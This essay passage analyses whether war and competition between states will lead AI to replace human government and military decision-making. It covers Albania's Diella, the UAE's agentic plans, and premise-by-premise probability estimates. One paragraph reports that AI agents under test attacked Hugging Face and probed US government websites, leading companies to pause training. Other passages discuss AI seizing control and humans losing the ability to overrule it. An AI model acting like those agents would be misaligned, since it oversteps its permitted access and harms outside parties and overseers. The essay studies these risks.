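Diella's work in procurement has also been slow to start. In November 2026, 14 months after the appointment, Rama presented a new system of centralised purchasing and said that work to set it up was beginning. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, while Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms don't have to collect papers for every bid. Those tasks are at steps one and two. They could still reduce corruption, for example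 by flagging a tender written to suit a single bidder, but they are much more limited than choosing the winner. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reported that Rama also announced a second assistant, "Gjoni", which will join Diella in the new system.

Anila Bisha, the actress who provided Diella's face and voice, sued Albania's government over their use and asked for €1 million. According to the Greek site Newsit, she had agreed to appear as an assistant on the state's website under a contract that ended in December 2025, and said she had never agreed to become a minister. An administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue, the newspaper *Ta Nea* reported in March 2026. The government called the lawsuit absurd.

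The state agency that built Diella, using technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, is also under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern people at the agency, not decisions by the software. But they expose a weakness in Rama's promise, because the people who write a program's rules, supply its data and buy its parts can take bribes even though the program doesn't. Critics such as Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, call Diella a smokescreen.

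Rama wanted Albania to join the European Union by 2030 and needed to show progress against corruption. The UAE's rulers wanted growth and prestige. Motives like these are common in peacetime, so governments do not need a war to announce that AI will run part of the state.

### Equipment within range of drones

The March strikes matter more for whether the UAE's plan can work than for why the government adopted it. An attack on a data centre hardly affects an office that processes permits on paper, but it can stop every application at once if AI agents do the work and the office has moved or dismissed its clerks. An attacker can disable a data centre without destroying the computers, because the cooling units and generators are often outside and easy to hit.

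The November strategy aims to run at least 90 per cent of the government's agentic AI systems on secure government infrastructure, and officials describe the FedAI platform as "sovereign". This should make it harder for a foreign company to cut off a ministry, a danger Ukraine faces with Gemini. But if "sovereign" means keeping the machines inside the UAE, most of the government's agents will run within range of the kind of drones that hit AWS. Ukraine faced the same choice in 2022 and copied its registers abroad.

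The UAE has considered putting data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Chris McGuire, a former American official, has suggested missile defence for data centres in the region. Both measures would add to the cost of a plan meant to save money, and neither would protect the undersea cables that carry data into and out of the Gulf.

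The government still works with AWS, whose buildings burned. On 27 November it named the company as one of nine partners that will train federal employees in agentic AI (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). Mira is due to open to the public four months later.

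## Does competition between states make the change inevitable?

The UAE and Albania announced AI-run government without an enemy forcing them to, and could have decided against it. According to the selection argument, such decisions make no difference in the long run, because competition removes the states that decide against AI-run government. The strongest form of the argument has five premises.

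1. A state that lets AI run its armed forces and government gains a decisive advantage over one that relies on people.
2. The advantage grows as people approve fewer of the AI's decisions.
3. Rival states cannot agree to hold back, or cannot keep such an agreement.
4. States that hold back anyway either disappear or copy the winners.
5. Nobody can reverse the change afterwards.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Many historians and sociologists reject it because they find people at every stage choosing what to build and how to use it. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered them with a general theory that military and economic competition limits which of these choices last. People can organise an army in many ways, but if one way wins wars, it will spread whether or not they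 like it. He thought both sides could be right at different scales. Competition may leave few options over centuries and across continents, while a single government has many over ten years.

Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology faster when they face more competition from other states, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. This is some evidence that war would speed the adoption of AI. It is weaker evidence that AI-run systems would replace traditional institutions, because a government can adopt a technology sooner, such as railways, without giving it any authority.

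### Whether AI control wins wars

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives a strong reason to doubt that AI control would be decisive. Lindsay treats modern AI as a prediction machine that uses past examples to fill in missing information. It can estimate the chance of rain, but someone still has to decide whether carrying an umbrella is worth the trouble. AI therefore needs good data and people who agree on what they want. Companies get both from stable institutions, such as technical standards, contracts and courts. War makes good data harder to get, because enemies hide and change their methods, and it weakens agreement, because governments argue about their aims while they fight.

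Lindsay therefore expects AI to work best in the parts of an army whose work is most like peacetime work, such as supply, personnel and medicine. He thinks armies that use more AI will depend more on people, who have to repair the systems, check the data and decide what to predict. An enemy can also corrupt the data or fight in ways the data doesn't cover.

He draws on the experience of David Parnas, a computer scientist who in 1985 resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's plan for automated missile defence. Parnas argued that nobody could write reliable software for this without knowing the enemy's weapons and decoys, and that nobody could test it under real conditions before a war. Soldiers and programmers had made earlier military software reliable by correcting it in the field. A missile war might last only 30 to 90 minutes, which would leave no time for corrections.

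AI has since improved in ways that weaken part of this case. Lindsay thought AI was poorly suited to tasks that need common sense and wide background knowledge, but language models now do many of them, and American planners used Maven in a real war. The war in Ukraine has shown that a long war can produce millions of training images. His point about institutions has held up better, because faster software doesn't correct an old map like the one apparently used at Minab. If he is right, a state that replaced its staff officers and civil servants with AI would lose the people who make the AI useful.

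*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) expects AI to change war profoundly but slowly. It compares AI with electricity, another general-purpose technology, and argues that such technologies affect armed forces broadly, after a long delay and partly through the civilian economy. Electricity gave armies searchlights and radio, and it helped factories make more weapons. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about half the mechanical power in American factories by 1920, because owners had to redesign the factories to benefit from them. On this view, the advantage goes to countries with many firms and engineers who can use the technology, and an army can't gain that advantage just by buying the newest system.

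The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about the civilian economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting that product widely used. They argue that use can't spread faster than organisations can change their habits and manage the risks, and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

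AI advanced extremely fast in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can all solve, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent in March. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent on the standard version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ordinary companies increased their use of AI more slowly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

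This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of ordinary firms, but AI companies may be an exception. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, so they are uncertain. If they are roughly right, an organisation that builds its work around AI can hand much of that work to AI within months. An army that reorganised this way before a war might gain a large advantage before its rivals could catch up.

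Even then, being first might not be enough. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany used tanks more systematically at the start of the Second, as *Superintelligence Strategy* points out. Germany then lost to countries that could build far more tanks.

### Taking people out of the decision

In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, described the pressure to let weapons act without human approval. Since at least the 1980s, some air defences have had an automatic mode that, once switched on, shoots down incoming missiles, because nobody could approve each shot in time. Scharre thinks that over several decades this kind of fighting could spread until thousands of drones fight each other along a whole front, while people give general instructions, like a coach on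 the sidelines. He quoted Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, who wondered how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

Each human check also takes up a larger share of the total time as software speeds up the work around it. Suppose soldiers need nine minutes to find a target and an officer needs one minute to review it. Dropping the review would save a tenth of the time. If software cuts the search to 30 seconds, dropping the review would save two-thirds of the time, which gives commanders a much stronger reason to do it.

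Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe a cycle in which AI makes combat faster and faster combat makes AI more necessary. They add that a leader who expects a 99 per cent chance of defeat without more autonomous weapons may accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, even if this could end in human extinction. If two rivals each take an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19 per cent, though each leader may have considered only their own 10 per cent.

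But speed helps only if the decisions are good enough. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm because he expected a real attack to be much larger. In 2010 trading programs reacted to one another so quickly that about a trillion dollars of share value vanished within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, but Scharre sees no equivalent for a war between automated forces. Generals who want to control how a war grows and ends therefore have a military reason to keep people involved in decisions.

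Armies can also drop human approval for some decisions and keep it for others. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that requiring explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks may matter more than approving every small engagement. Under such a rule, missile defence would be at step four on the scale of authority, while a nuclear launch would stay at step three. This would greatly change how armies fight, but it gives little reason to replace a parliament or court. Few of their decisions must be made within seconds, and delay in a tax appeal, for example, doesn't affect the outcome of a war.

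### Whether rivals can agree to hold back

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, can show why restraint is difficult. Suppose two rival states each score 3 points a year if both keep human approval and 1 point if both remove it. If only one secretly removes it, that state scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state therefore scores one point more that year by removing approval, whatever its rival does. So both remove it and score 1, although both would prefer 3.

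But states deal with each other for many years. If the honest state discovers the cheating after a year and removes approval too, the cheat has gained 1 point and then loses 2 points every year, so it is worse off by the end of the second year. If the head start is worth 10 points instead of 4, the cheat gains 7 points, and the later losses take four years to outweigh that gain. If the head start destroys the rival, there are no later losses. Agreement is therefore hardest when an early lead is decisive and cheating is difficult to detect.

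AI is difficult to inspect. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a drone's software makes it wait for approval or lets it attack on its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* doubts that states would keep a voluntary moratorium on dangerous AI, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that restraining AI is much harder than restraining nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, partly because the same AI has civilian and military uses. His paper is a consultant's preliminary draft, written with AI assistance, and he devised the index he uses to compare these cases, but the difficulty with civilian uses is real.

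Chemical weapons show that enemies can hold back even in a total war. The main powers had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War but did not use it on most battlefields. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, but countries could still keep it, and the United States had not ratified the protocol. Fear of retaliation probably mattered more than the treaty. President Roosevelt promised in 1943 not to use gas first but to respond in kind if the enemy did. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but its experts wrongly suspected that the Allies had them too.

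States showed much less restraint towards people who could not retaliate. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered Jews and others in gas chambers. Gas was also relatively easy to give up on the battlefield, because masks protected soldiers, the wind could blow the gas back, and it seldom decided a battle. AI that finds targets or organises supplies is much more useful, so armies are unlikely to renounce AI as a whole.

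A ban on a particular use is more realistic. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No inspectors enforce their statement, but neither country gains much by letting software start a nuclear war, so both have a reason to keep to it.

AI companies also showed restraint in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. AP reported that OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in September, after its agents probed American government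 websites.

So competitors can stop for a while without being driven out of the market at once. However, these companies were not at war, where a month's delay may lose a city rather than some customers. They also stopped because their own systems had misbehaved, whereas the selection argument is that states cannot give up a system that works well when a rival is about to use it against them.

### What happens to states that hold back

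Tilly's count of Europe's vanished states is good evidence that competition once removed weak governments, but conquest has since become much rarer. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that states rarely disappeared through violence after 1945, and she attributed much of this to a norm against conquest. Alliances and nuclear weapons also protect states that would lose a conventional war. Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that conquest is still a danger, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI might find hidden missile submarines or shoot down a retaliatory strike. But for now, a country can lag behind its rivals for decades and survive.

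States copy only some of what their rivals do. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, its rulers eventually bought modern weapons, introduced conscription and built railways, but they kept an emperor. In the 20th century, democracies, monarchies and communist dictatorships all used tanks, aircraft and computers. War tests how well a state fights and supplies its army, but puts much less pressure on how it appoints judges or who decides on pensions. *No True Scotland* collects older cases in which societies took surprisingly different technological paths, and argues that they are evidence against a single inevitable path. Critics could object that premodern societies faced weaker competition.

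Economic competition might push governments to automate offices that war would not. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that countries relying on people for economic development or regulation could fall behind those that give more power to AI. An investor may prefer a country that issues a building permit in an hour to one that takes a year. This gives governments a good reason to automate permits. But many countries with slow officials have survived for a long time, and an automated permit office can still answer to a minister.

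Rivals may also intervene before anyone wins. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one country a monopoly on power, by hacking it or bombing its data centres. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres show that such sites are hard to protect. Sabotage could stop one state from pulling far ahead, but it could also start a war. It would do little to stop all the major powers from automating at a similar pace.

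### Citizens the state no longer needs

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power even if no state is conquered and no AI system tries to seize control. Citizens influence the state by voting, but also because it needs their taxes, labour and military service. The bargain between governments and mass armies was one result of this need. Police officers, soldiers and clerks can also refuse orders. If AI does people's work and companies using AI pay most of the taxes, a government will have less reason to listen to its citizens.

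Suppose a government collects 90 of every 100 units of tax from workers and 10 from AI companies. A general strike that halves the workers' payments costs it 45 units. If it instead collects 10 from workers and 90 from AI companies, the same strike costs it only 5. The workers still have the right to strike, but the government can ignore them without losing much revenue.

In this scenario elections continue and parliament still meets, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. AI may also help the police predict and break up protests. Taxing AI companies to support people who lose their jobs could make the problem worse, because people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them.

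Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with the example of rentier states, which get most of their income from resources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, repeats the comparison but overstates it by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman have used oil money to pay for schools, hospitals and public jobs, although their citizens have little say in government. Norway was already a democracy with strong institutions when it found oil, and it remained one. These cases suggest that a government's independence from taxpayers is most dangerous where citizens already have little power.

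Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this describe only the pressures that push society further in the same direction, and leave out the strikes, protests, new parties and laws that a large loss of power would probably provoke. He draws on the historian Alex Roland, who compared military technology to an open door that people can choose whether to go through. In July 2025, for example, Ukrainian protesters forced parliament to restore the independence of the anti-corruption agencies.

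Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such resistance works because governments still need people. Ukraine's leaders needed soldiers, taxpayers and European money in 2025, and could not ignore them all. If AI removed that need, later protests might fail. So citizens have the best chance of setting limits while the state still depends on their work. At that stage, though, the danger may not seem urgent enough for them to try.

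*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how the change could then become irreversible. Companies and armies would need AI to keep up with other AI, people would lose the skills to do the work themselves, and switching the systems off would cut off food, power and money. The paper compares this dependence to reliance on the electricity grid, which no country could shut down without enormous harm.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument, because a state can depend on AI and still be able to overrule it. No modern state can do without electricity, but governments still regulate power companies, and engineers can shut down one power station while others keep running. The Pentagon could not easily return to planning with thousands of analysts, but it could replace Claude with other models. Dependence could become hard to separate from being unable to overrule AI if ministers also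 relied on AI to check whether the other AI systems were working properly, a role that power stations don't have.

### What the premises add up to

Even if each premise is likely, all five together may not be. Suppose each one is 80 per cent likely, given that those before it are true. Out of 100 possible futures, AI control gives a decisive advantage in 80. In 64 of those, the advantage also grows as human approval disappears. Rivals fail to agree in 51 of those, the states that hold back disappear or copy the winners in 41, and the change is irreversible in 33 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

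The 80 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. If each premise is 95 per cent likely, the whole chain is 77 per cent likely, but if each is 60 per cent likely, the chain is 8 per cent likely. For the whole chain to be 95 per cent likely, which is still a little short of inevitable, each premise would have to be about 99 per cent likely.

Breaking a prediction into many steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People tend to forget that the later steps often become more likely if the early ones come true. In the game described above, for example, a decisive early lead makes it harder for rivals to agree. Someone who allows for this might give the later premises more than 80 per cent.

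The sum also leaves out other routes to replacement. A ruler might hand government over to AI to save money or avoid depending on officials, as the UAE's plan could eventually allow. AI systems might also take control against everyone's wishes, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a separate danger. If such routes led to replacement in a fifth of the other 67 futures, they would add about 13, bringing the total to about 46.

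On the evidence so far, 80 per cent seems too high for the premise that states must copy the winners or disappear, at least if copying means replacing courts and parliaments as well as automating weapons. That figure seems more reasonable for the premise that removing human approval brings an advantage, but mainly in fighting where seconds count, such as missile defence and drone combat. Competition is therefore a strong reason to expect more military AI, but a much weaker one to expect the end of traditional institutions.

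### A war over Taiwan

In the wars discussed so far, the supply of computer chips continued. A war over Taiwan could increase demand for AI while cutting off much of its hardware. Taiwan is usually estimated to make about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. That estimate goes back to a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which put Taiwan's share of the most advanced manufacturing capacity at 92 per cent in 2019. TSMC, the main Taiwanese manufacturer, has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, so the current share is probably somewhat lower.

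Suppose a country has 100 units of AI computing power and expects to add 150 in the next year. Without a war it would finish the year with 250. If a war cuts the supply of new chips by 90 per cent, it adds only 15 and finishes with 115, less than half of what it had planned. If a tenth of its old chips also fail during the year, it has 105.

The country could still run the AI models it already had, and better software might get more work out of each chip. If it doubled that work, 115 units would do as much as 230 did before. Training new models would probably suffer more, because it ties up many chips for a long time and the armed forces would want them for other work.

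A government could also take computing power from civilian users. Suppose the armed forces use 5 of the country's 100 units at the start of the war and the government gives them 20 more. Military computing power rises fivefold, although the country's total hardly grows. So war could speed up the military use of AI even while it slowed AI development as a whole.

The United States already has some of the necessary law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still allows the president to put defence orders first and allocate scarce materials. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions it as a way to direct chips to a government AI project. Seizing chips outright would be harder. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could pass a law allowing seizure, but the government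 might not need to own the chips, because it could order cloud companies to reserve time on them for the armed forces.

A chatbot, a bank's fraud checks and a ministry's AI agents may all run on the same rented machines. If the armed forces took a fifth of those machines during a war, other users would have less computing power, and a tax office that had dismissed its clerks might have to stop answering letters. The war would then increase the use of AI in military headquarters but reduce it in some civilian offices, contrary to the prediction that war would lead AI to replace both at once.

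If the fighting destroyed Taiwan's factories, China would lose access to them too, but *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that an invasion would hurt Western AI more because China has invested heavily in making its own chips. The paper reports that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within a decade at 10 per cent or more. American and European governments are paying for new factories at home, but these take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory for advanced chips in May 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024. A country that lost Taiwan's output would probably have to fight the first years of the war mostly with the chips it already had.
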